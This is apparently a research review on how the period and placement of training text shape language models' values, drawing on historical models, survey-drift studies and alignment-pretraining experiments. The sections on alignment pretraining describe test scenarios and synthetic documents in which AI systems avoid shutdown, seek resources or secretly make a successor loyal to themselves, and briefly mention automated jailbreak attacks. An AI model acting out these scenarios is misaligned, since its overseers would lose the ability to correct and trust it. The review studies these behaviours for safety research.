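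Models are weakest at using information about when they learned something to settle conflicts. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents containing false facts, then told it "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense. This lowered its belief in the false facts only slightly. The ones it did abandon when challenged were mostly those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The model had learned all the false facts equally late, so the difference is explained by their plausibility rather than their position in training.

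Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for internal signs of doubt in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They translated the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared when the model processed a false fact it had not been trained on, but hardly at all for the false fact it had learned in fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the model did not represent the new belief as false. It might still have represented the belief as recently learned, which the test would not detect.

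It is also unclear whether models have a general procedure for settling conflicts that could use training order. Pham (2026) studied contradictory facts stored in four models in *Where Knowledge Collides* and found that the conflicts were often resolved in the final layers. The training-order signal is also strong in the later layers, so it would at least be available there. But Pham found no single circuit for handling conflicts, and suggests that separate circuits may hold the competing facts.

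A model that used training order might favor the newest information instead of discounting it. In chronological pretraining, the latest text is usually the best guide to the text that comes next, so training would reward giving it more weight. Shuffled models may prefer older facts because more documents state them, so that preference isn't evidence that they discount new information. A return to old attitudes after value training could mean that the training had only a shallow effect.

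The argument is even more speculative for values. None of the training-order experiments taught a model a norm, and the six sets of names didn't contradict one another. The probes also used activations recorded while the model processed a particular name, whereas an attitude to caning is spread over many texts and isn't tied to a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave contradictory training data to future work. One could test this directly by teaching a model one norm early and the opposite norm late, then shifting its activations along the training-order direction to see whether its default answer changes.

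## What models trained only on old text show about values

Historical models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, show how much the period of the text can affect a model's values. If replacing all the training text hardly changed a model's moral answers, reordering the same text probably wouldn't change them either. But even if a model trained only on text from before 1931 approves of caning and a web-trained model condemns it, their disagreement doesn't show how a model would answer after training on the old text and then the new text.

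### The main historical models

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters and the largest historical model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin is a better comparison than a commercial chatbot, which differs from talkie in size and post-training as well as in the period of its text.

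Talkie and its twin differ in more than the period their training text comes from. Text from before 1931 is transcribed from scanned pages by software that makes many mistakes. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie scored below its twin on general tests, and Levine and colleagues suspect that transcription errors and a different mix of subjects explain part of the gap.

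TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, has an earlier cutoff and less data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913 and trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on them for about 2.6 passes. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, so it represents people whose books a university library kept, and only a narrow range of opinion in 1913.

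ChronoGPT is a series of 26 models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers made it for financial research, where training a model on next year's news would spoil a test of forecasting. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained the first model on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, for about three passes, and then continued year by year on another 65 billion tokens. Unlike talkie and TypewriterLM, this series therefore uses chronological pretraining. It still can't show how order affects values, because it has no shuffled counterpart and the researchers tested only language skills and predictions of stock returns. Asking all 26 models about caning would at least show whether the default answer changes from year to year, but any jump around 2013 would be hard to interpret because the developers began adding text from Common Crawl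 then.

### How later facts and norms get in

A cutoff excludes later text only if the documents are dated correctly. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronistic phrases, yet an early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version reproduces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated modern documents or from introductions and footnotes added later to old books. TypewriterLM's developers also had to remove library stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses.

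Leaked facts are fairly easy to detect. Both teams gave their models short descriptions of historical events and measured

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

where P is the probability the model assigns to the description. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, as it should. For Llama 3.1, which has read about all these periods, it stayed comparatively flat. No similar test exists for norms, because people had already condemned caning in print before 1913. If a modern editor's introduction deplores an author's views on discipline, a test about events won't reveal that the model has read it.

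Modern norms can enter a model more directly through post-training. The examples that teach a model to answer questions usually come from living people or modern chatbots, and they reflect those sources' manners and opinions. Levine and colleagues instead built talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model anachronistically. After this training, the smaller version answered in "listicles". The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but a modern judge may well rate answers higher when they express modern attitudes.

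Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM with a rule about vocabulary. They accepted an example answer y, based on a historical passage p, only if

words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected everything else. The rule keeps out modern words, and an answer assembled from an old passage will usually keep its outlook. But it doesn't check opinions. If a passage calls the rod necessary, an answer that calls it "not necessary" passes as long as "not" is on the list. Language models also ranked or filtered the examples, which gave modern preferences another way in.

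The question-answering version of ChronoGPT is more exposed to modern values. For *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) took about 425,000 examples from modern collections, 67,000 of them written by GPT-3. They had GPT-4.1 discard any example that mentioned something people first learned of, or came to care about, after 1999. The resulting models never correctly named a president elected after their cutoff, which is decent evidence that later facts didn't leak in. But the filter could still pass a 2023 answer that advises parents never to hit a child, because the answer contains nothing unavailable in 1999. Fine-tuning models from different years on the same modern examples would probably also make their moral answers more alike than their pretraining text alone would.

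### Opposite answers on ten of twelve questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of moral answers so far, between talkie and GPT-5.5. The study mainly tested whether contact with a model from 1930 would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral, and it did. This required moral questions that both models could answer.

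They started with about 420 survey wordings, many of them from Gallup polls first run between 1935 and 1969, and 44 questions from the US General Social Survey, which began in 1972. To choose the 44, they had ranked the survey's questions by how far American opinion had moved and taken the biggest mover in each category. They then dropped questions that a model from 1930 couldn't understand and questions about facts. After two of the researchers had rated the rest for moral weight and fit with the period, 41 remained, and the team used 12. These covered

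- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception and abortion
- premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage and openly gay teachers
- capital punishment, euthanasia and police permits for guns
- the physical punishment of children

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". They sampled each model's one-word answer 25 times and generally took the majority as its position. The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve questions.

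That is a large difference, but Yakura and colleagues warn that it isn't an estimate for moral questions in general. They looked for contested questions and picked some of them because opinion had moved, so models from different periods should be expected to disagree. The procedure also made GPT-5.5 take sides more often than it otherwise would have. In 94 of 300 initial draws, almost a third, it commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts.

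A model's default answer can be unstable, as talkie's was on physical punishment, the topic on the list closest to caning. The researchers used its answer that spanking is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", but they classed the question as two-sided because talkie argued both for and against spanking when asked repeatedly.

Talkie's majority verdict agreed with the oldest available poll on five of the eight questions taken from Gallup. The three mismatches needn't be errors, because those polls date from years or decades after talkie's cutoff and the people who wrote books and newspapers were not typical of the public. But they mean talkie's verdicts can't be used as a measure of American opinion in 1930.

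The disagreement also can't be attributed entirely to the date of the text, because GPT-5.5 has had far more post-training and its developer deliberately shaped how it handles moral questions. It is unclear whether the tested version of talkie had any instruction tuning, since it is described as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as not instruction-tuned in another. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff, but talkie's web-trained twin is a much closer match than GPT-5.5. Testing the twin on the same twelve sentences would be easy and informative.

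### Nine centuries on top of a modern model

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a much longer span of history. The project is meant to help AI systems keep up with moral change instead of locking in present values. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and produced 18 models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st. They started each model from Meta's Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, rather than from scratch. They trained it further on the text of one century, and finally on about 3,000 questions and answers chosen to be neutral about values and free of references to any period.

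To measure the models' values, they used 5,104 multiple-choice questions, some from existing questionnaires and others that a language model had generated from these. They turned each model's answers into 19 numbers. Some numbers show how often the model puts one moral rule, such as not deceiving people, ahead of another. Others show how much weight it gives to considerations such as loyalty or authority, and whether it leans toward a traditional or a modern worldview. They then compared the centuries by cosine similarity:

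similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the lists of numbers for two models, and a similarity of 1 means the lists have the same proportions.

Similarity in worldviews mostly fell as the centuries got further apart, but similarity in what psychologists call moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) stayed high between all centuries. The researchers suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been relatively stable throughout history.

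Because the starting model was modern, another possible explanation is that the extra training barely changed Llama's moral answers. The 38 gigabytes are roughly ten billion tokens for all nine centuries, while Llama 3 had already trained on about 15 trillion. The researchers also used Mistral-7B, another modern model, to clean the historical texts and translate older English into modern English, which may have softened some of the attitudes in them. Cosine similarity also tends to be high whenever all the numbers are positive. If one model scores 0.6 on loyalty and 0.4 on fairness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6, their similarity is still 0.92, although they rank the two considerations in opposite order.

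A published sample suggests that much of the modern model remained. When asked how God and the King are related, the larger 13th-century model answered, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A 13th-century writer is unlikely to have described this belief from the outside, as one custom among several. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

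The worldview result is still some evidence that further training on old text can change a model's answers, but it isn't evidence about a model that has never seen modern text. The models behind that result were trained in an order similar to a run that starts with the web and ends with the oldest documents.

A modern model can also pick up an old style while often failing to convince experts. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on passages from 1905 to 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written gave the model's output almost the same spread of dates as real passages. Experts then saw four unlabeled answers to a question and chose the one they thought came from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, whereas random guessing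 would have given each answer 25%. The test used topics that people understood differently a century ago, including non-European places, but it doesn't show whether outdated facts, attitudes or something else made the model's answers less convincing.

### Knowing a norm, voicing it and holding it

A model can know that most people once approved of spanking, write a persuasive defense of it on request, and condemn it when asked directly, so each of these needs a separate test.

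| What the model does | What a tester might ask | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the norm | What share of Americans approved of spanking in 1930? | An accurate estimate |
| Voices the norm | How would an American schoolteacher in 1930 defend spanking? | An answer that fits the speaker and the period |
| Holds the norm by default | Is it acceptable to spank a child who misbehaves? | Approval across many wordings, with no period mentioned |

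A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. For example, Talkie might approve of spanking but be unable to estimate how many Americans agreed, because its training text contains few opinion surveys.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can answer as someone from a particular time and place would. They wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, each with a stated context. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. For open models, they checked whether the model gave an authentic answer a higher probability than several false or anachronistic ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for talkie and its twin, both without post-training.

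| Task | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing phrases and sentences | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Answering in a stated role or form | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

The twins share an architecture and a computing budget, so comparing them gives cleaner evidence than the comparison with GPT-5.5 that the period of the text changes a model. But this evidence concerns how well a model represents a period, not whether it endorses the period's norms. When models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than historical ones, although none was fully persuasive. So a model can voice an old norm without having trained only on old text.

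It is hard to tell whether a model without post-training holds a value or only voices it, because the model continues whatever text it receives. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters continued with a stock antisemitic stereotype of a tavern-keeper. Given a neutral opening from a newspaper report, a model with 349 million parameters wrote a birth notice. These are single samples from two different models. Still, the prompt for the hostile passage had already named the topic in the language of the time, so the passage shows that the model can produce such text, but not that it does so by default.

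### Which period a modern model assumes

Web text describes the norms of many decades, so a model trained on it could answer an undated question according to any of them. Two studies asked models to estimate how a country's population would answer survey questions. Although the results concern the models' knowledge of norms rather than their own positions, an undated estimate shows which period's norms a model treats as current.

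*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares four current models with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries every few years for decades. The study combines the answers to ten questions, on subjects such as religion, obedience and national pride, into a position on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The models were asked for the same answers for 40 countries. When the question named a country but no year, the models' placements were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the latest survey. This is fairly accurate, because the average country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map.

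For each country, the researchers identified the period a placement matched best by finding the nearest survey since about 1999. They also measured how much of the real change the models reproduced when the prompt named each survey year.

| Model | Average lag behind latest survey, in years | Countries where latest survey fits best | Share of real movement reproduced | Timing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
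| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 36% | 0.45 | +0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 42% | 0.58 | +0.049 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | about 57% | 0.68 | +0.003 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | about 57% | 0.56 | +0.123 |

The first two columns cover the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, and the third gives medians for the ten that had moved steadily in one direction.

The lag in the first column probably overstates how old-fashioned the models are. A model can't match a survey later than the latest one, so random error in a placement can only make the match too early. Picking one of a country's three or four surveys at random would give the latest about 30% of the time, not far below Claude's 36%. Averaged over countries, all four models matched the latest survey best. Three of them also placed countries further toward self-expression than the latest survey did. Most countries have been moving in that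 direction, so those three were, if anything, ahead of the surveys on that axis.

The last column comes from a test of whether the models know when values changed. Because most countries moved in the same general direction, a model could do well by moving every country steadily toward secular and self-expression values. Daryani and colleagues therefore compared each of the model's steps from one survey to the next, m_t, with the country's real step over the same years, s_t. They then repeated the comparison with the periods shuffled:

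timing signal = average of cos(m_t, s_t) − average of cos(m_t, s_π(t))

Here cos is 1 when two steps point the same way, and π stands for the shuffling. If a model has learned only the general trend, shuffling makes no difference and the signal is near zero. Gemini's signal was clearly above zero, and Claude's was barely above it. The signals for GPT-5.5 and Qwen could not be distinguished from zero. The test is weak for countries with three surveys, which have only two steps to swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT-5.5 also showed a signal, but Qwen did not. The models did worse where a trend had reversed. In six such countries, they reproduced both the sharp turn and at least half of the movement in only four of 24 cases.

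Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, looked at individual questions instead of a combined map. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair comparing answers to the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year, and asked six models to predict the full spread of answers. To avoid simply testing ignorance, they kept, for each model, only the three quarters of questions on which its undated prediction came closest to the results from some survey year.

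When no year was named, the models' predictions matched the newest survey best in only 46% to 48% of cases. This shows that the models have no strong tendency to answer for the latest year, but not that they prefer the past, because the older years together offer more chances of a match. Naming a year helped little. Where opinion had shifted between two surveys, the predictions for both years were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of pairs. Canadian attitudes to abortion, for example, changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 predicted nearly the same answers for both years. Naming the older year improved predictions in all six models only when opinion had shifted very strongly.

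Adding a date to a prompt works much better for questions about officeholders. In the cases Hossain and colleagues selected, a prefix such as "In 2024:" usually switched the model to the newer name. One likely reason is that articles often name who held a post in a given year, while few give the share of people who approved of something. A model may have to infer past opinion from the arguments people made at the time, but the arguments on both sides can stay much the same while the number of people who accept them changes.

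## Whether early or late exposure has more effect on a model's values

A developer who has text from every period still has to decide when in training to present it. Historical models can't settle that question because they leave text out rather than move it to a different point in training. In more relevant experiments, researchers insert documents written to teach particular values, usually rules for how an AI system should behave, at different points in training, without ordering the text by date. Some researchers expect such documents to work best when included from the first step of pretraining, while others think a small amount near the end works nearly as well.

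### The case for each position

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue for teaching values from the start of training. Developers usually build a model's abilities first and add values in post-training, but Aydin and colleagues regard values added this way as superficial and easy for users to get around. In their view, a model learns most of its reasoning patterns in pretraining, along with whatever values the text contains. That text comes from a huge number of authors who disagree, so the model learns to imitate them all without adopting any one set of values. By the time post-training begins, it may be too late to instill values deeply. If the text reflected one set of values from the first token, bad traits might be harder to establish later, and the model's skills would be harder to separate from its values.

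They would also put the material in a deliberate order, with simple definitions of honesty first, historical cases of corruption next, and hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law last. This order makes sense if early lessons change what a model learns from later text. For example, a model might learn something about morality from every novel in its training data if it already has a concept of betrayal, but only the plot if it doesn't. This premise matters most for chronological pretraining. If it is right, a model that began with Victorian school manuals and one that began with the modern web might learn different things from the same modern article against caning.

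Aydin and colleagues report no experiments. They also accept that a model needs basic language ability before it can take part in dialogue, which weakens the case for teaching values from the very first tokens. A model that is still learning which words are common will probably learn little from a definition of honesty.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the premise that moral concepts come from pretraining. It found that models had directions in their activations corresponding to all five moral foundations before any post-training, and that post-training only altered these directions. But a model can have a clear concept of authority without approving of it. The paper also compares pretraining with post-training, so it doesn't show whether the first half of pretraining matters more than the second.

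The argument for late exposure is mainly practical. A developer can add documents to a nearly finished model, test the result and try again without repeating pretraining. Recent updates have also had less time to fade. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the models' intended principles, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. The documents improved the results at every amount of fine-tuning they tried, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. The researchers didn't test adding the documents earlier, but the practical argument holds if late documents work nearly as well and need only a small fraction of the compute.

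### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Much of the evidence for late exposure comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model trained on many descriptions of misbehaving AI systems will behave the same way. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary data, and another had data without documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

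The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant two actions. The aligned action respects what its developers want, and the misaligned one would help it pursue its own goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The synthetic news articles, research papers and stories described AI systems in situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect would extend to those questions too. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

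| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary plus negative documents | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary plus positive documents | 9 | 6 |

Positive documents had by far the largest effect, including on questions they didn't cover. Negative documents had a small effect, and only on questions they covered. Filtering helped, but much less than adding positive documents, possibly because many of those documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the decision to resist it.

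All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. Most of the difference from pretraining therefore remained, but post-training made the model with positive documents slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety examples that dealt with dangerous or toxic requests instead of deception and power-seeking.

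After post-training, the model pretrained with negative documents was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior might make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, a bad influence in pretraining can leave the finished model better behaved, and nobody could predict the finished model's default values from the base model alone.

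### The same documents near the end

Tice and colleagues also compared three placements. They had no run in which the documents appeared early and then stopped.

| Placement | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text while present |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 1% |
| Midtraining only (the last 9%) | 0.5 billion | 1% |
| An extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 50% |

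The paper describes the extra stage as the final 1% of training, but at 1 billion tokens it was closer to 0.2%.

Before post-training, documents that started later changed the model's choices more, for better or worse. After post-training, the model that saw positive documents throughout made the fewest misaligned choices, at 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the extra stage. (These figures presumably come from tests without the request for a harmless assistant, since the first model scored 9% with it.) Negative documents that came late could also raise misalignment measured after post-training, although those spread throughout had not.

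A developer could reasonably conclude that the late version is the better choice, because it came within two points of the best result while using a tenth of the synthetic text and starting from an existing model. With only one training run for each placement, the two-point gap could be due to chance.

The comparison provides less evidence about the effect of training position itself, because the first two rows of the table also differ in the amount of synthetic text, and the last two in how concentrated it was. If half of the text in a model's last billion training tokens is about well-behaved AI, the model might change a lot because that text is so concentrated, rather than because it came last.

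One result, however, weakens the case for early exposure. The model with documents throughout was trained on the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion tokens of them beforehand. If the early documents had prepared it to learn more from the late ones, its choices should have changed more than the other model's, but before post-training they changed less. Perhaps it already predicted such documents well, so the late ones produced only small updates.

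Late documents may also have a narrower effect than the multiple-choice results suggest. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers started with a model the size of the company's o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues, and another on the same amount of the negative ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

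On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In most tests of ordinary chat, the positive and negative documents had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. The three models scored about the same on average in tests that required carrying out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The OpenAI researchers suggest that if positive and negative stories about AI both improve behavior in chat, the model may be learning that the topic matters and not which side to take. They also suggest that the effects might last better if the documents were inserted earlier, but they didn't test this. The effects of late documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reversed a motivation from midtraining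 by changing 2% of the later fine-tuning examples.

### Starting safety training at different times

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) more directly varied when they introduced safety material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models received safety material starting 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training and continuing to the end. Before that point, they trained on text that a filter had judged safe. A fourth model trained only on the safe text.

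The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain why the content was dangerous, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one set of runs, the researchers also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker when the text became harmful. They could then use SafeBeam, which generates ten candidate answers in parallel and discards those in which the model gives the marker a high probability.

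The models were tested after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this can make a model less likely to refuse. The table shows which starting point gave the safest answers.

| Stage tested | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
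| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four after pretraining. That fits the weak results of filtering in the study by Tice and colleagues. The researchers also tested the models with automated attacks meant to bypass their safeguards. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks better than the others, but with ordinary sampling the starting point made no noticeable difference.

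Starting early did improve the model's ability to recognize harmful content. A linear probe separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models that had safety material from the beginning, especially when that material included the marker. SafeBeam relies on this ability, which is probably why an early start helped there. An early start gave no advantage with ordinary sampling, where the model has to act on the distinction without help.

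An earlier start also meant more safety material. If its share of the text stayed constant, the model that started at 20% saw 80% as much as the one that started at 0%, and the model that started at 60% saw 40% as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity alone can't explain the results because more material didn't always make a model safer. However, some intermediate amount could still work best regardless of when the model sees it. The researchers could have tested this by giving the late starters a higher concentration of safety material, so that every model finished with the same total.

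All three models kept training on safety material until the end, so the study measures the effect of adding it earlier. With ordinary sampling, including safety material in the first 20% of training had no benefit and may have done some harm. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model first needs a stable grasp of language, and that safety material before then might compete with basic learning and teach only shallow rules. There was no sign that starting early reduced general ability, as the average score on standard ability tests was 37.2% when safety material started at 0% of training and 35.6% when it started at 60%.

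These tests mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is only one kind of value. A model could reliably refuse such requests and still have no settled view on honesty, loyalty or caning.

### The same reflections, spread out or saved for the end

Only Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, set out to change the position of value-laden text while keeping its amount fixed. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. A language model then added a first-person reflection to each of about 51 million web documents, roughly 10% of the total, commenting on the document in light of the constitution. A classifier had flagged half of this annotated text as harmful, and the other half was a random sample of the rest. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and came to 2.7 billion tokens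 in total, about half a percent of the training text.

The researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In one model, the reflections appeared in their documents throughout pretraining. In a second, they appeared only in a final stage while the learning rate fell to zero. A third had them in both stages. The other two had no reflections, and one of these was trained with the harmful documents filtered out. All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections.

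To match the first two models, the researchers reused the annotated documents in the final stage but computed the loss only on the reflections. Both models therefore learned from the same reflections and the same ordinary text. The match isn't perfect. The late model's final stage lasted 72,895 steps instead of about 25,000, because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence. The late model also processed those documents twice. According to an appendix, the final stage reused only the harmful documents, but the number of steps fits the full set.

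Two tests measured values. The first had 678 questions, each with four actions, only one of which complied with the constitution. Small models tend to choose whichever letter comes first regardless of content, so the researchers showed each question four times with the options rotated and added up the results:

score(o) = ℓ_1(o) + ℓ_2(o) + ℓ_3(o) + ℓ_4(o)

Here ℓ_r(o) is the log-probability that the model gave to the letter for action o in rotation r. Every action appears once under each letter, so any preference for a particular letter cancels out. The action with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

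The second test used moral dilemmas from an existing benchmark and measured how often a model chose an action involving deception, power-seeking or another risky behavior. When Minder and colleagues checked the benchmark's labels for risky behavior, they found only 42.8% clearly correct, so they used only those. The models ranked in the same order with the original labels.

The model with reflections throughout chose the action that complied with the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model with ordinary data. On the 217 hardest questions, it beat the late model by about 14 percentage points. In the dilemmas, it chose risky actions about 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than the models with no reflections. But in dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction from humans, the model with ordinary data behaved best.

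The late model resisted attempts to extract harmful answers as well as the others or better. Minder and colleagues conclude that late training is enough for this kind of robustness but not for deeper values. They also found that the advantage of starting early grew with scale. Smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, showed gaps of only 7 points on the hard questions and 4 in the dilemmas. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there were only two scales, which differed in both model size and amount of text, and one run of each kind.

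### Whether the early part made the difference

The better model in this comparison was trained on reflections from beginning to end, so its exposure was both early and late. Its advantage might come from starting early, from spreading the reflections over more of training, or from training on each reflection alongside ordinary text at a high learning rate. Separating these explanations would require a model whose reflections stopped partway through training.

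If the early start did matter, it was probably because the first reflections changed what the model learned afterward, as the early position predicts, rather than because the first updates survived. Minder and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. At those settings, an update shrinks to 37% of its original size after 50,000 steps. By the end of a run of about 254,000 steps, an update from the first tenth would have shrunk to roughly 1%.

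A comparison before post-training offers some support for this. The same late stage reduced risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model that had already seen reflections throughout, but had little effect on the one that hadn't. The earlier exposure therefore seems to have made the late reflections more effective. Tice and colleagues found something closer to the opposite with their documents. The benefit of adding late reflections also didn't last, and after post-training the model with reflections in both places did about as well in the dilemmas as the one that had them only throughout.

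Most of the difference from ordinary training appeared only after post-training. Before post-training, the model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the model with ordinary data scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the matching post-training answers with the original answers from public collections, the advantage in the dilemmas mostly disappeared. They say post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned from the reflections, which they call persona binding. They also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections throughout still cited the missing article, on average 21% as often as before, while the model with ordinary data never did. So some of what the assistant expressed must have come from pretraining.

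The kind of text may matter as much as its position in training. Half a billion tokens of late documents worked well for Tice and colleagues, while 2.7 billion tokens of late reflections barely changed the model's choices in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* show AI systems facing much the same choices as the test. The reflections comment on web pages, so the model has to extend their principles to situations they never mention. Late exposure may be enough to teach behavior that the documents depict, while general principles may need more varied contexts over a longer period. This would also fit the late model's success at resisting harmful requests, since its post-training includes refusals. But this is only a conjecture, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

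The form of the text also seems to matter. Smaller models trained on third-person reflections or plain summaries scored little higher on the constitution test than those trained on neither. Old books and newspapers seldom present their attitudes as the assistant's own, so an experiment with first-person reflections may overestimate how strongly ordinary writing from an early period would shape an assistant's values.

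### Calendar order remains untested

No published study appears to have trained models on the same value-laden text in chronological, reversed and shuffled order and then measured their values. The nearest experiments each did only part of this. *Specialists Learn Faster* used the same records in chronological and shuffled order, but tested knowledge of facts, not values. Elgaar and Amiri reordered the same samples by linguistic measures and found that models went through the same broad phases of learning in every order, but they didn't measure values. Saha and colleagues measured how well models represent attitudes from different years, but they tested only finished models. They suggest that training on sources from different periods might correct the models' static picture of opinion.

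A formula in *Specialists Learn Faster* makes it possible to estimate how useful the year would be as a cue for norms. Suppose a model ignores the year and gives answer v to question i with probability r(v|i). In a stretch of training data where the actual frequencies are Q, its average loss in bits is

loss = H_Q(V|I) + Σ_i Q(i) KL(Q(V|i) ‖ r(V|i))

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the question is known. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in that stretch, and it is zero when they match.

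Suppose 90% of old documents and 10% of new ones approve of caning, and there are equally many of each. In shuffled data, a model that ignores the year does best by predicting 50% approval, with a loss of 1 bit per document. Using the year lowers the loss to 0.47 bits, so training favors linking each norm to its period. In the new part of a chronological run, a model can reach 0.47 bits by predicting 10% approval regardless of the year. Using the year wouldn't lower the loss further, which would favor the new norm as the model's general answer, though other clues to the period would weaken the effect.

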